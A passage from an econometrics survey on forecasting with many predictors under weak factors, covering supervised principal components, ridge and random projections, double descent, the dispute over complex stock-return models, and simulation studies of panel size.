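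The factors can affect different predictors. Suppose one factor affects 20 predictors and another affects 300 different ones. If we select the 20 and any 20 of the 300, each factor affects half of the 40 selected predictors.

Under this assumption and some conditions on the noise, Giglio and colleagues prove that the forecast converges to the predictable part, γ′f_T (αf_T in their notation). Each estimated factor has an error of order 1/√(qN) + 1/T, so the number of selected predictors takes the place of N in the strong-factor case. Irrelevant predictors affect the result only through log N, because the largest chance correlation in a panel grows very slowly with its size. In 100 months, the largest of 500 chance correlations is about 0.3, and the largest of 50,000 is about 0.4. The bound for ordinary principal components instead contains N^(1−α)/T, which increases a hundredfold for the same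 enlargement if N₀ stays fixed.

The procedure may stop before it has found every factor, but the subset assumption guarantees that it misses nothing that matters for the target. The argument is short. Let γ̃ be the coefficients of the target's residual on the factors when the procedure stops, and take the factors to be uncorrelated with variance one. Predictor i then has covariance λ_i′γ̃ with that residual. The squares of these covariances, summed over the subset, equal

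γ̃′Λ₀′Λ₀γ̃ ≥ κN₀‖γ̃‖²

By the stopping rule, fewer than qN predictors have a covariance above c. If no squared covariance exceeds a constant M, the sum is at most MqN + c²N₀. Combining the two inequalities gives

‖γ̃‖² ≤ (MqN/N₀ + c²)/κ

The theorem requires both qN/N₀ and c to go to zero, so γ̃ also goes to zero. In the limit, a missed factor can remain in the predictors but not in the target. With κ = M = 1, N₀ = 200, 20 selected predictors and c = 0.1, the bound on ‖γ̃‖² is 0.11, which is small but not negligible. In a real panel, the forecaster doesn't know any of the constants.

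The guarantee of consistency allows the procedure to miss a factor with a very small effect on the target. If the factor's coefficient is of order 1/√T, the covariances it produces are no larger than those that arise by chance, and the procedure may select nothing and forecast zero. The resulting error goes to zero as T grows, but it is as large as the usual sampling error, so a standard confidence interval would be wrong. To recover every factor and obtain valid intervals, Giglio and colleagues need at least as many targets as factors, with coefficients that together reveal every factor. The reverse mistake, picking up a strong factor unrelated to the target, only adds one unnecessary regressor.

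Factors of bounded strength remain out of reach, because no subset in which they are strong can keep growing.

### Scaling and selecting together

Hounyo and Li (2026), in *Forecasting economic time series in the presence of weak factors*, combine the two approaches. They multiply each predictor by its predictive slope, as in scaled principal components, and then iterate selection, extraction and projection on the rescaled panel. They provided the theory in August 2026 in *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak*, proving that the combined method is consistent under the same subset assumption and converges at the same rate as the version without scaling.

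Scaling can help when the selected predictors also respond to a factor that is irrelevant to the target. Suppose half of them have loadings of 0.9 on the relevant factor and 0.1 on the irrelevant one, and the other half have loadings of 0.6 and 0.5. With many predictors, the first component mixes the two factors and has a squared correlation of 0.88 with the relevant one. Multiplying each predictor by its loading on the relevant factor, which the slope estimates, gives more weight to the first half and raises the squared correlation to 0.94. Hounyo and Li prove that, with one component and equal noise variances, scaling never raises the asymptotic error if every selected predictor loads more heavily on the relevant factor and its two loadings have the same sign. They list three other patterns of loadings with the same result.

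They also show that neither method is always better. Scaling brings the weights closer to optimal if the predictors with larger slopes also have less noise. If the noise is equal and the predictors share only relevant factors, scaling may increase the error. In the 500-predictor example, the 20 relevant series are equally informative and should have equal weights, so unequal estimated slopes can only make the weights worse.

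The August article also covers panels in which the target is quarterly and the predictors are monthly. Averaging each predictor over the quarter would discard the order of the months, so Hounyo and Li use a mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which estimates a weight for each past month. To avoid a separate coefficient for every month, they make the weight on month j proportional to exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²), so that two parameters determine twelve monthly weights. They use these weights to compute each predictor's slope, then extract monthly factors from the selected predictors and jointly estimate the factors' coefficients and monthly weights. Because the weights are estimated, the theorem also requires √T/(qN) to go to zero. With 60 quarters and 100 selected predictors, this ratio is about 0.08.

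### Predictors in a table

Some panels have two dimensions even within one month, such as 50 countries with 40 economic indicators each. The forecaster could treat this as a list of 2,000 predictors, but the structure contains information, because a country that matters for one indicator probably matters for others. Hou, Gao and Tsay (2026), in *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors*, published a version of target-guided selection for such tables in November 2026. Their model is

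X_t = R F_t C′ + E_t

where X_t is the table for month t, F_t is a small table of factors, R holds the loadings of the rows and C those of the columns. A weak factor has non-zero loadings for only some rows and some columns.

If 10 countries and 8 indicators are active, only 80 of the 2,000 cells contain any signal. Irrelevant columns make the row loadings harder to estimate, and irrelevant rows make the column loadings harder to estimate. Hou and colleagues call this cross-mode signal dilution. For a table with p rows and p columns, where p^δ of each are active, their condition for estimation from the full table reduces to p^(3−4δ) going to zero, which requires δ above 3/4. With 100 rows, that means more than about 32 must be active. Having more months does not relax this requirement.

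Their remedy is to screen countries first and then indicators. Suppose that in 100 months of data the active cells have correlations of 0.3 with the target, while the others have chance correlations that average 0.08 in absolute value. The average absolute correlation over all 40 indicators is then about 0.12 for an active country and 0.08 for an inactive one. The forecaster keeps the countries with high averages and then averages each indicator's absolute correlations over these countries only. If the first step kept the right countries, active indicators now average 0.3, compared with 0.12 over all 50 countries, while inactive ones still average 0.08.

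Hou and colleagues prove that this screen selects exactly the active rows and columns with probability approaching one, and that the factors are then strong in the smaller table. But the screen makes only one pass, so every active row and column must be correlated with the target. The 50-country panel therefore must not contain a country that is useful only for what it lets the forecaster subtract, like the second half of Giglio and colleagues' two-factor panel.

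### Selection and the forecast share one sample

All these methods measure correlations with the target in the same months they use to fit the forecast. In the 500-predictor example, the target had no shock, which made the relevant predictors easy to find. Suppose instead that a shock accounts for half of the target's variance. The correlation of a relevant predictor with the target then falls from 0.45 to 0.32, and the 20 predictors most correlated with the target in the sample include about 15 relevant ones and 5 spurious ones. The sample correlations of those 15 average about 0.35, above the true 0.32, because relevant predictors whose sample correlations happened to be low were not selected.

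The estimated factor's squared correlation with the true factor falls only modestly, from 0.82 to about 0.78, because the component gives most weight to predictors that move together, and the five spurious ones are only weakly correlated with the rest.

The result is more misleading when there is no factor at all. If all 500 predictors are pure noise, the 20 most correlated with the target have an average absolute correlation with it of about 0.24. Because they are all correlated with the target in the sample, they also tend to be correlated with one another. Their first component explains nearly half of the target's variance over the 100 months but has no value for forecasting the next month. The fit within the sample is therefore no evidence that a selected component will forecast well.

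The threshold c is meant to stop the procedure in such a case. The twentieth-largest correlation is about 0.21 in pure noise and about 0.26 when the factor is present and the shock accounts for half of the target's variance. That difference is large enough to be useful if the noise is independent across predictors. Correlated noise makes the screen less reliable. If each of 25 categories of predictors has its own shared noise, then in 100 months of data, on average about one category's shared noise will have a correlation with the target above 0.2 by chance. The predictors in that category then pass the screen together, and principal components extract their shared noise as though it were a factor.

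Giglio and colleagues choose the number of selected predictors and the number of factors by cross-validation. They divide the sample into three consecutive blocks and, in turn, estimate on two and measure the fit on the third. This exposes spurious predictors only if the forecaster repeats the selection within each pair of blocks, because screening once on the whole sample would let the held-out months influence the choice of predictors. The method is close to ordinary principal components when it selects very many predictors, and it overfits like partial least squares when it selects very few. With 100 months, each validation block has only about 33, so the choice of how many predictors to select is uncertain.

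Validation can't help if no subset of the predictors loads strongly on the factor. Suppose all 500 predictors have loadings of 0.1, instead of 20 having loadings of 0.5. The sum of squared loadings is still 5, so principal components of the whole panel do as well as before, with a squared correlation of 0.67 with the factor. But the sum for any 20 predictors is now only 0.2, and their squared correlation with the factor can't exceed 0.17 even if the loadings are known. Giglio and colleagues exclude loadings that shrink uniformly towards zero for this reason. A forecaster who suspects that many predictors each contain a little of the signal should keep them all.

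## Keeping every predictor and shrinking the coefficients

When many predictors each contain a little of the signal, selecting a few of them discards most of it. Ridge regression keeps all N predictors and penalizes large coefficients instead. It chooses the coefficients b that minimize

(average squared error over the past T months) + λ × (b_1² + … + b_N²)

The forecaster chooses the penalty λ, and any positive value gives a unique solution, even when N exceeds T. Boot and Keijsers point out that a Bayesian calculation with a normal prior centred on zero for every coefficient gives the same forecast. A larger penalty corresponds to a stronger prior belief that the coefficients are small.

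### Gradual and all-or-nothing shrinkage

Regressing the target on all the principal components gives the same forecast as regressing it on all the predictors, so we can compare diffusion index forecasts with ridge regression one component at a time. A diffusion index forecast multiplies each component's least-squares coefficient by 1 if the forecaster keeps the component and by 0 otherwise. Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the component's sample eigenvalue and λ is the ridge penalty.

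| Eigenvalue | Two principal components | Ridge, λ = 4 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

If the second component is shared noise and the third is a true factor, a forecaster who keeps two components loses the factor. Ridge with λ = 4 keeps half of the factor, along with 60% of the noise component. This is why ridge performed better than principal components when Boot and Keijsers simulated small panels with weak factors and persistent noise.

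Averaged random projections, which Boot and Nibbering applied to macroeconomic forecasting in 2019, also keep every predictor. The forecaster draws an N × k table of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and uses its columns as weights to form k mixtures of the predictors. Regressing the target on these mixtures gives one forecast. The forecaster repeats this with new random weights and averages the forecasts. The method needs on the order of N log N draws, or roughly 600 for 127 predictors.

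Random weights help because a component with a large variance dominates most random mixtures, so most of the regressions capture it, while a component with a small variance has little influence on any of them. Averaging the regressions therefore shrinks the small components most, as ridge does. The multipliers always add up to k. With k = 1 and two components whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1, the multipliers are exactly 3/4 and 1/4, the same as for ridge with λ = 3. Keeping only the first principal component would give multipliers of 1 and 0.

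### Why weaker factors are harder for ridge

In 2008 De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin showed that ridge forecasts are consistent in a factor model, but their error bound fell more slowly than the one for principal components, even with strong factors. In 2024 they proved that ridge and principal components forecasts are asymptotically equivalent in settings that allow some weak factors. Boot and Keijsers note that this proof needs further assumptions that do not fit Bai and Ng's model of weaker factors. They improved the 2008 result within that model, showing that ridge and random projections match the convergence rate of principal components when factors are strong, but can converge more slowly when factors are weaker and N grows faster than T.

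The reason is that a single penalty has to preserve the factor and suppress the noise. It should therefore be small compared with the factor's eigenvalue and large compared with the noise eigenvalues. With constants set to one, the factor's eigenvalue is N^α, and the largest noise eigenvalue is about N/T when N exceeds T. The table uses T = 100 and sets the penalty λ to the geometric mean of these two eigenvalues, which gives the two aims equal weight.

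| α | Factor kept, N = 400 | Noise kept, N = 400 | Factor kept, N = 10,000 | Noise kept, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a strong factor, both eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, so enlarging the panel preserves the separation. For a weaker factor, the separation from the noise narrows as N grows. The forecaster then has to reduce the penalty relative to N to keep the factor, which also admits more noise. Principal components avoid this compromise because they keep a factor in full even when it is only slightly stronger than the noise, provided the forecaster keeps the right components.

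The next table shows how much the data must grow to halve Boot and Keijsers's bounds on the forecast error. In the first two columns of figures, N and T grow in proportion, the noise may persist from month to month, and each figure is the growth needed in both N and T. In the last two, T grows like √N, the noise is independent over time, and each figure is the growth needed in N.

| α | Principal components, T ∝ N | Ridge, T ∝ N | Principal components, T ∝ √N | Ridge, T ∝ √N |
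|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 256 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

If the noise is independent over time and N and T grow in proportion, ridge has the same rate as principal components at every α.

These bounds assume that predictors are related to the target only through the factors. Boot and Keijsers cite a 2023 result by He for a model in which each predictor's idiosyncratic noise also has a small effect on the target. Ridge is then optimal because it uses the many small contributions that a diffusion index discards. Stock and Watson's tests on 132 US series could have missed such contributions.

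### Forecasting after a perfect fit

If N exceeds T, the ridge coefficients approach the minimum-norm solution as the penalty shrinks towards zero. This solution has the smallest sum of squared coefficients among all those that fit the past data exactly. For example, suppose the data cover one month, in which the target and ten predictors all equalled 1. Any ten coefficients that add up to 1 fit exactly. The minimum-norm solution sets each to 0.1, so the next forecast is the average of the ten predictors.

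Under the earlier formula σ²N/(T − N), the least-squares error grows without limit as N approaches T from below. At N = T only one set of coefficients fits the past exactly, and those coefficients are usually very large. Kelly (2025) explains in *The Virtue of Complexity* that as N rises beyond T, more sets of coefficients fit exactly, so the smallest of them becomes smaller and its forecasts less volatile. The error therefore falls a second time, a pattern known as double descent.

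Small coefficients do not guarantee a good forecast, since a forecast that ignores the predictors has the smallest coefficients possible, all zero. In *Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression*, Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp (2020) show when the second fall in forecast error produces a useful forecast. They use the effective rank of the predictors' covariance matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For 1,000 independent predictors with equal variances, the effective rank is 1,000. If a single factor accounts for half of each predictor's variance, the effective rank is about 2. They prove that if the effective rank is much larger than T, the minimum-norm forecast does no better than forecasting zero every time.

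The table compares the two cases with T = 100. The predictable part of the target and its shock both have variance one. In the factor panel, all loadings and noise variances also equal one. Each entry is an approximate calculation of how much a method's mean squared forecast error exceeds the shock's variance. Forecasting zero would give an entry of 1. "Regression" means least squares when N is below T and the minimum-norm solution when N is above T.

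| Predictors | Regression, independent predictors | Regression, one strong factor | Principal components, one strong factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.02 |
| 110 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When the predictors are independent, the second fall in forecast error only brings it down to the error of always forecasting zero. A hundred months of data cover a small share of the directions in which 10,000 predictors can vary, so the regression misses nearly all of the signal. If the predictors share a factor, nearly all of the signal lies in one direction, and a hundred months are enough to learn it.

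The regression has still fitted every past shock to the target, but two things limit the harm. First, it fits those shocks with thousands of tiny coefficients on the predictors' noise. In a new month the noise is different, and diversification averages most of it out, leaving an added variance of about σ_ε²T/N. Second, the predictors' noise acts as a ridge penalty. The minimum-norm forecast depends on a T × T matrix in which each entry multiplies the predictor values of two months and sums over the predictors. When N is large, the noise nearly cancels in entries for two different months. It does not cancel on the diagonal, where each month is multiplied by itself. There it adds about the same amount to every entry, as a ridge penalty does.

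For one factor with noise of variance one, this hidden penalty multiplies the correct forecast by about 1/(1 + δ), where δ = N/(dT) and d is the sum of squared loadings. For a strong factor, δ is close to zero. Giglio and colleagues found the same shrinkage for principal components. Bunea and colleagues prove a bound with the same structure, in which the bias term is proportional to N/(Tξ), where ξ is the ratio of the weakest factor's eigenvalue to the largest noise eigenvalue. If ξ grows like N^α, the bias disappears only if N^(1−α)/T goes to zero, which is also Bai and Ng's condition for principal components.

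A low effective rank is not enough, because the target must also depend on the factors rather than on the predictors' individual noise. In the factor panel, the best linear forecast gives each predictor a coefficient of 1/(N + 1). As N grows, these coefficients go to zero and the forecast improves. If the target instead depended on particular predictors with coefficients that stay large, the minimum-norm solution would generally shrink those coefficients too much.

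### Thousands of features for stock returns

The best-known claims for very large regressions concern the US stock market. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, 2022) suppose that returns depend on a few known predictors through an unknown function, which a regression on many nonlinear transformations of those predictors, called features, can approximate. They prove that, with suitable shrinkage, adding features beyond the number of months improves the expected forecast and the performance of a trading strategy based on it. They conclude that an analyst should use the largest model she can compute.

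To test this, they forecast the monthly return of the US market from 15 predictors: 14 standard ones, such as the dividend yield and interest rates, and the previous month's return. The data run from 1926 to 2020. They drew random weights, formed a weighted sum of the 15 predictors and took its sine and cosine, repeating this to create up to 12,000 features. They then ran ridge regressions on the latest 12, 60 or 120 months and invested in proportion to each forecast. They averaged the results over 1,000 sets of random weights.

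The table compares a ridge regression on 12,000 features with a linear ridge regression on the original 15 predictors, both using the same heavy penalty. R² is the out-of-sample gain over forecasting zero. The annualized Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. The information ratio is a similar measure for the part of the return that market exposure does not explain.

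| Months | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio (t-statistic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 predictors | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 (3.1) |
| 12 | 12,000 features | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 (2.9) |
| 60 | 15 predictors | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.9) |
| 60 | 12,000 features | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 (2.3) |
| 120 | 15 predictors | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 (1.2) |
| 120 | 12,000 features | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 (2.2) |

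The features improved R² for every window and the information ratio for the 60- and 120-month windows, but they hardly changed the Sharpe ratio for the 12-month window and lowered it for the other two. Shrinkage made a much larger difference. Without a penalty, the linear model with 12 months of data, where N was close to T, had a Sharpe ratio of −0.11. Kelly and colleagues also report that the large model reduced its investment before 14 of 15 recessions, which they interpret as something it learned from the data.

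Unlike added predictors in a factor panel, the 12,000 features are all transformations of the same 15 series, so they add flexibility but no new measurements. If the dividend yield measures expected returns with an error, that error enters every feature that uses the yield, and averaging over features can't remove it.

### A momentum rule in disguise

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, starts from a property of any minimum-norm forecast with more predictors than months. The forecast is a weighted sum of the past targets, and the weights depend only on how similar each past month's predictors are to today's. With thousands of random features, the similarity between months t and t − k is approximately

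exp(−2‖x_t − x_{t−k}‖²)

where x_t contains the 15 original predictors. With decades of data, this could work well, because the method would find earlier periods that resembled the present and average the returns that followed. With 12 months, the most similar month is usually the latest one, because the dividend yield and most of the other predictors change slowly. The forecast therefore gives the most weight to recent returns, which makes it a momentum rule. When the predictors are volatile, all past months look less similar to today and the weights shrink, so the strategy also invests less in turbulent periods. Nagel argues that this accounts for its retreat before recessions.

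To check this, Nagel built a rule without regression that averages the past 12 returns with linearly declining weights and divides by the recent variance of the predictors. He compared it with a regression on 12,000 features, fitted to 12 months of data with almost no penalty. The regression strategy had an information ratio of 0.26, and the simple rule had 0.39. Controlling for the rule's returns reduced the regression strategy's abnormal return by about two thirds and its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. Nearly all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

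Two further tests show that the method imposes the momentum pattern instead of learning it. Nagel first added an artificial component to the returns so that they tended to reverse. A method that learned from the data should have adapted or at least stopped trading on momentum, but the strategy kept its positive weights on recent returns and lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19. The t-statistic was −1.8, so the loss is less certain than the reason for it. He then randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in each predictor. This destroys linear relationships between the surprises and returns but preserves the predictors' persistence and changing volatility, and the information ratio fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23.

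Nagel's main tests use almost no penalty, but heavy penalties give a similar result. Elmore and Strauss (2025), in *Is Complexity Virtuous?*, found that heavily penalized forecasts from random features were 97.5% correlated with a simple average of the past 12 returns. This may explain why 15 predictors and 12,000 features had nearly the same Sharpe ratio.

Other critics question how the gains were measured and how far they extend. Nagel reports an objection by Berk that no investor could have earned the published Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 separate strategies. Buncic found that performance no longer rises with complexity if one averages the forecasts from different random draws before evaluating them. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) reports that the gains end at about ten features per month of data in theory and fifty in practice, far below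 the thousand that Kelly and colleagues reached. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, shows that below a certain penalty, ridge regression on random features can't beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. If the relationship between predictors and returns changes after estimation, beating that forecast requires a stronger signal.

### The authors' reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, answer that the challenges "have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish the nominal number of features from a model's effective complexity, which shrinkage reduces. According to Nagel, they reply to Buncic that an average of many small models is a large model, so the forecasts his test treats as simple are complex. This is a fair objection to Buncic's comparison but not to Nagel's, which uses so many features that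 the order of averaging hardly matters.

They also ran a placebo test with artificial predictors that were as persistent as the real ones, and the strategy did not succeed with them. This result does not count against Nagel's explanation, which depends on both persistence and changing volatility, because the artificial predictors had constant volatility. His sign-flipping test preserves the changes in volatility, and the gains remain.

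Another part of the defence is that poor forecasts can hide real predictability. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, consider forecasts that are weighted sums of past targets. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the forecasts. Past shocks then add σ_ε²L to the squared error. If there were nothing to predict, the out-of-sample R² would be about −L, so a better result than this indicates a signal. Their lower bound on the R² of a forecaster who knew the true relationship is

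(R² + L)/(1 + L)

If L is 0.5 and the measured R² is −10%, the bound is 27%. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the variance in US market returns is predictable in principle, compared with the 1–2% that the best models achieve with monthly data.

The estimate depends on the strong assumption that shocks to returns have constant variance and are independent of the predictors in every month. But stock volatility changes over time, and a jump in prices immediately lowers the dividend yield, which is one of the predictors. Even if the 20% is right, it measures predictability that the models failed to capture, so it doesn't show that a regression on 12 months of data captured any.

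Kelly and colleagues have shown that having more coefficients than observations is not in itself a reason to expect a model to fail, and that shrinkage matters more than the number of coefficients. Nagel has made a strong case that their market-timing results do not reflect successful learning, and he reports the same mechanism with windows of 60 and 120 months. He does not reject large models in general. Didisheim and colleagues, in a related study of individual stocks, found substantially better performance with 360 months of data than with 12, and Nagel takes this as a sign that the model was learning. For the single series of market returns, the shortest window did best, which is hard to reconcile with learning.

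### Is the signal dense or sparse?

Ridge suits a dense signal, which is spread over many predictors, while selection suits a sparse signal, which is concentrated in a few. In a 2021 article, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri tried to infer from the data which kind of signal was present. Their Bayesian model estimates both the probability that a predictor has no effect and the amount by which to shrink the remaining coefficients. Across six datasets from macroeconomics, finance and microeconomics, the results mostly favoured a wide range of models, often with many predictors, over any single sparse one. Chen and colleagues cite the article as evidence that sparsity is difficult to detect in economic data. Fava and Lopes challenged this reading in 2021 by showing that the apparent density depends on the prior distribution chosen for the coefficients.

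A factor model explains why the question is hard to settle. When the target depends on a strong factor, the best forecast gives some weight to every predictor that responds to the factor, so the signal is dense. But a few of those predictors forecast nearly as well as all of them. In the earlier strong-factor example, going from 10 predictors to 100 lowered the mean squared forecast error by only 8%. In a short record, chance variation can easily hide a difference that small, and many different sets of ten predictors would forecast about equally well.

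Forecast accuracy also does not settle whether the truth is sparse, because ridge can win even when it is. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Shen and Xiu that dense methods tend to do better than sparse ones when the signal is weak compared with the noise, even if only some predictors matter. The sparse method in this comparison is the lasso, which penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. If each useful predictor has a correlation of 0.05 with the target, and chance correlations in 100 months are typically about 0.1, no method can reliably tell which predictors are useful. The lasso still keeps some and drops others, while ridge can combine many weak signals without identifying any of them. As Laguerre summarizes the result, ridge beats a forecast of zero in this setting only if the penalty stays substantial. The nearly unpenalized regressions in the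 stock-return dispute do not meet that condition.

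## Simulation experiments on adding predictors

Simulations can measure how large an error is with, for example, 100 predictors and 100 months, whereas theorems usually give only the rate at which it shrinks. A researcher chooses a factor model, draws the factors and the noise at random, and computes a panel and a target from them. The researcher knows the true factors and can therefore compare the estimates with them directly, which is impossible with economic data.

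### Clean, noisy and correlated series

Boivin and Ng ran the largest of these experiments. Each panel had one to three factors and 20 to 60 "clean" series with independent noise. To these they added up to 15 noisy series and up to 60 correlated series. The noisy series also responded to the factors but had larger independent noise, and the correlated series had noise that contained some of the clean series' noise. They varied the numbers of series, the strength of the signal, the number of factors and the number of components they kept, and simulated each of the 12,150 resulting configurations 1,000 times.

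They mainly measured accuracy by the share of the true factors' variation that the estimated factors explain. This share averaged 0.60 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.99. To summarize the results, they regressed accuracy on the features of the panels and the squares of most of those features. The table shows the predicted effect on accuracy, from the fitted equation, of one change at a time.

| Change | Effect on accuracy |
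|---|---|
| From 20 clean series to 40 | +0.10 |
| From 40 clean series to 60 | +0.05 |
| From no noisy series to 11 | +0.11 |
| From 11 noisy series to 15 | −0.01 |
| From 1 correlated series to 20 | −0.06 |
| From no links per correlated series to 30 | −0.09 |
| Keeping one component too few | −0.22 |

A link here means that a correlated series shares the noise of one clean series.

Boivin and Ng report that noisy series help until there are about 22 of them and then hurt. The fitted effect of n noisy series on accuracy, in hundredths, is 1.925n − 0.088n², which returns to zero at about 22 series. However, each additional series lowers accuracy from about the eleventh on. Both figures depend on the shape of the fitted curve, because no panel had more than 15 noisy series. A quadratic fitted to gains that only level off will also turn down eventually, so the experiment is stronger evidence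 of diminishing gains than of a reversal.

The harm from correlated noise is clearer. A correlated series resembles an industry sub-total that shares the errors of the series around it. If each correlated series is linked to the same 30 clean series, with coefficients drawn from the experiment's range of 0.05 to 0.7, about 84% of its noise variance comes from those 30 series. The noise in any two correlated series then has a correlation of about two thirds. Noise shared this widely enters the principal components as if it were a factor.

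Boivin and Ng also included an index of noise correlation, the largest row sum of absolute covariances divided by N. They report that raising it by 0.01 lowers accuracy by almost 0.01. That estimate ignores the squared term, which reverses the effect above an index of 0.24, and the simulated values went up to 0.45. The number of correlated series and the number of links are firmer evidence that correlated noise lowers accuracy, since their fitted total effects are negative over the whole simulated range.

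### When 40 series do almost as well as 100

Boivin and Ng's other experiment has two factors, which they suggest thinking of as real activity and prices. All the noise is independent. Output series have a loading of 0.8 on activity, and price series have a loading of 0.6 on prices. Interest-rate and stock-market series respond weakly to both factors. Interest-rate series have loadings of 0.4 on activity and 0.1 on prices, while stock-market series have loadings of 0.1 on activity and 0.4 on prices. The last group is pure noise. One target depends only on activity and the other only on prices, and both are equally predictable.

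In the table, accuracy is again the share of the factors' variation that the estimates explain, so a value near 0.5 means they capture only one of the two factors. The errors are squared differences between the forecast and the predictable part of the target, relative to the size of that part, so a forecast of zero would have an error of 1.

| Panel | N | Accuracy, two components | Activity error, one component | Price error, one component | Price error, two components |
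|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 price | 20 | 0.467 | 0.991 | 0.284 | 0.299 |
| 20 output, 20 price | 40 | 0.944 | 0.222 | 1.070 | 0.300 |
| The same 40 and 40 pure noise | 80 | 0.942 | 0.223 | 1.070 | 0.304 |
| 20 output, 20 price, 40 stock-market | 80 | 0.955 | 0.825 | 0.579 | 0.253 |
| 20 output, 20 price, 20 interest-rate, 40 stock-market | 100 | 0.955 | 0.594 | 0.838 | 0.251 |
| The same 100 and 40 pure noise | 140 | 0.954 | 0.594 | 0.838 | 0.252 |

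With two components, 40 informative series recover the factors almost as well as 100 do, with an accuracy of 0.944 against 0.955. The gain looks small partly because accuracy with 40 series is already close to the maximum of 1. Going from 40 to 100 series cuts the unexplained share by a fifth, from 0.056 to 0.045, and the error for the price target by a sixth.

Adding the 60 series does not improve the forecast of the activity target, whose error with two components stays at about 0.19. With independent noise, a series's information about a factor is proportional to its squared loading divided by its noise variance. By this measure, the added series increase the information about prices by 71% but about activity by only 12%, because the 20 output series already measure activity well.

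Adding 40 pure-noise series to the panel of 40 lowers accuracy by only 0.002, which agrees with the formula for factors of bounded strength. The price factor has a strength d of about 15 relative to the noise in the price series. Boivin and Ng do not state how many months they simulated, but with 100 months, adding the noise series would raise the part of the error that comes from estimating the loadings, c/[d(d + 1)], from 0.0017 to 0.0033. This part would equal the error that remains when the loadings are known only if the panel had about 1,500 series.

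### Why the two experiments disagree

In the large experiment, accuracy rises steeply with the average share of a series' variance that the factors explain. Boivin and Ng take this as a sign that adding series with large noise may be undesirable. But adding the 40 pure-noise series halves that average, from about 0.57 to 0.28. The fitted equation predicts that this would reduce accuracy by about 0.29, more than a hundred times the actual fall.

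The average can be low because every series measures the factors poorly or because useless series dilute a core of good ones. The regression uses the same coefficient for both cases, although dilution does little harm when the core is good, the noise is independent and the forecaster keeps enough components. Many panels in the large experiment had correlated noise or more factors than the forecaster kept components, so the fitted equation is a poor guide to the effect of adding useless series to a good panel.

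### Oversampling

Adding series can make a forecast worse even when all of them are informative. With 20 price series and one component, the error for the price target is 0.284. Adding 20 output series raises it to 1.070, slightly worse than a forecast of zero. The sum of squared loadings is now 12.8 for activity and 7.2 for prices, so the first component follows activity. Adding a second component, which follows prices, lowers the error to 0.300.

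Boivin and Ng call a panel oversampled when it is more informative about some factors than about others. Forecasting from an oversampled panel can require more components than the target has factors. The price target, for example, depends on a single factor but needs two components because that factor ranks second. Criteria that count the factors in a panel do not address this problem, since they do not identify where the target's factor ranks.

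Balancing the panel does not solve the problem either. With 40 stock-market series added, the sums of squared loadings are nearly equal, at 13.2 for activity and 13.6 for prices. Because the stock-market series respond to both factors, the first component mixes the two and forecasts both targets badly (0.825 and 0.579). Two components again work well for both. Boivin and Ng suggest estimating each factor from its own group of series, and later try this on US data.

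An extra component adds little error by comparison. Keeping three components instead of two in the panel of 40 raises the price error from 0.300 to 0.311. Extra components are more harmful when the aim is to estimate the common part of every series rather than to make one forecast. In the simulations of *Consistent estimation of high-dimensional factor models when the factor number is over-estimated* (2018), keeping even slightly too many components made the largest error of ordinary principal components much bigger than that of modified estimators, and the gap tended to grow with N.

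### A faint factor in up to 2,000 predictors

Giglio and colleagues tested a much more severe dilution. Their panels have two strong factors and a third with sizeable loadings on only about 100 predictors, whether the panel has 200 or 2,000. Its remaining loadings are small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise violates the assumption of equal variance and no correlation between months. The target depends on its own previous value and the third factor. The table gives the mean squared error of the forecast relative to the predictable part of the target, averaged over 1,000 panels. Each method's settings were chosen by cross-validation.

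| Months | Predictors | Principal components | Partial least squares | Supervised principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 120 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 120 | 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

In the small panel, selecting predictors by their correlation with the target does not reduce the error and barely raises it. In the large panel, selection cuts the error by about 40% or more compared with principal components, but with 60 months of data the error is still more than twice as large as with 200 predictors. Selection thus removes only part of the error caused by adding 1,800 predictors, and a forecaster who knew which ones to leave out would do better.

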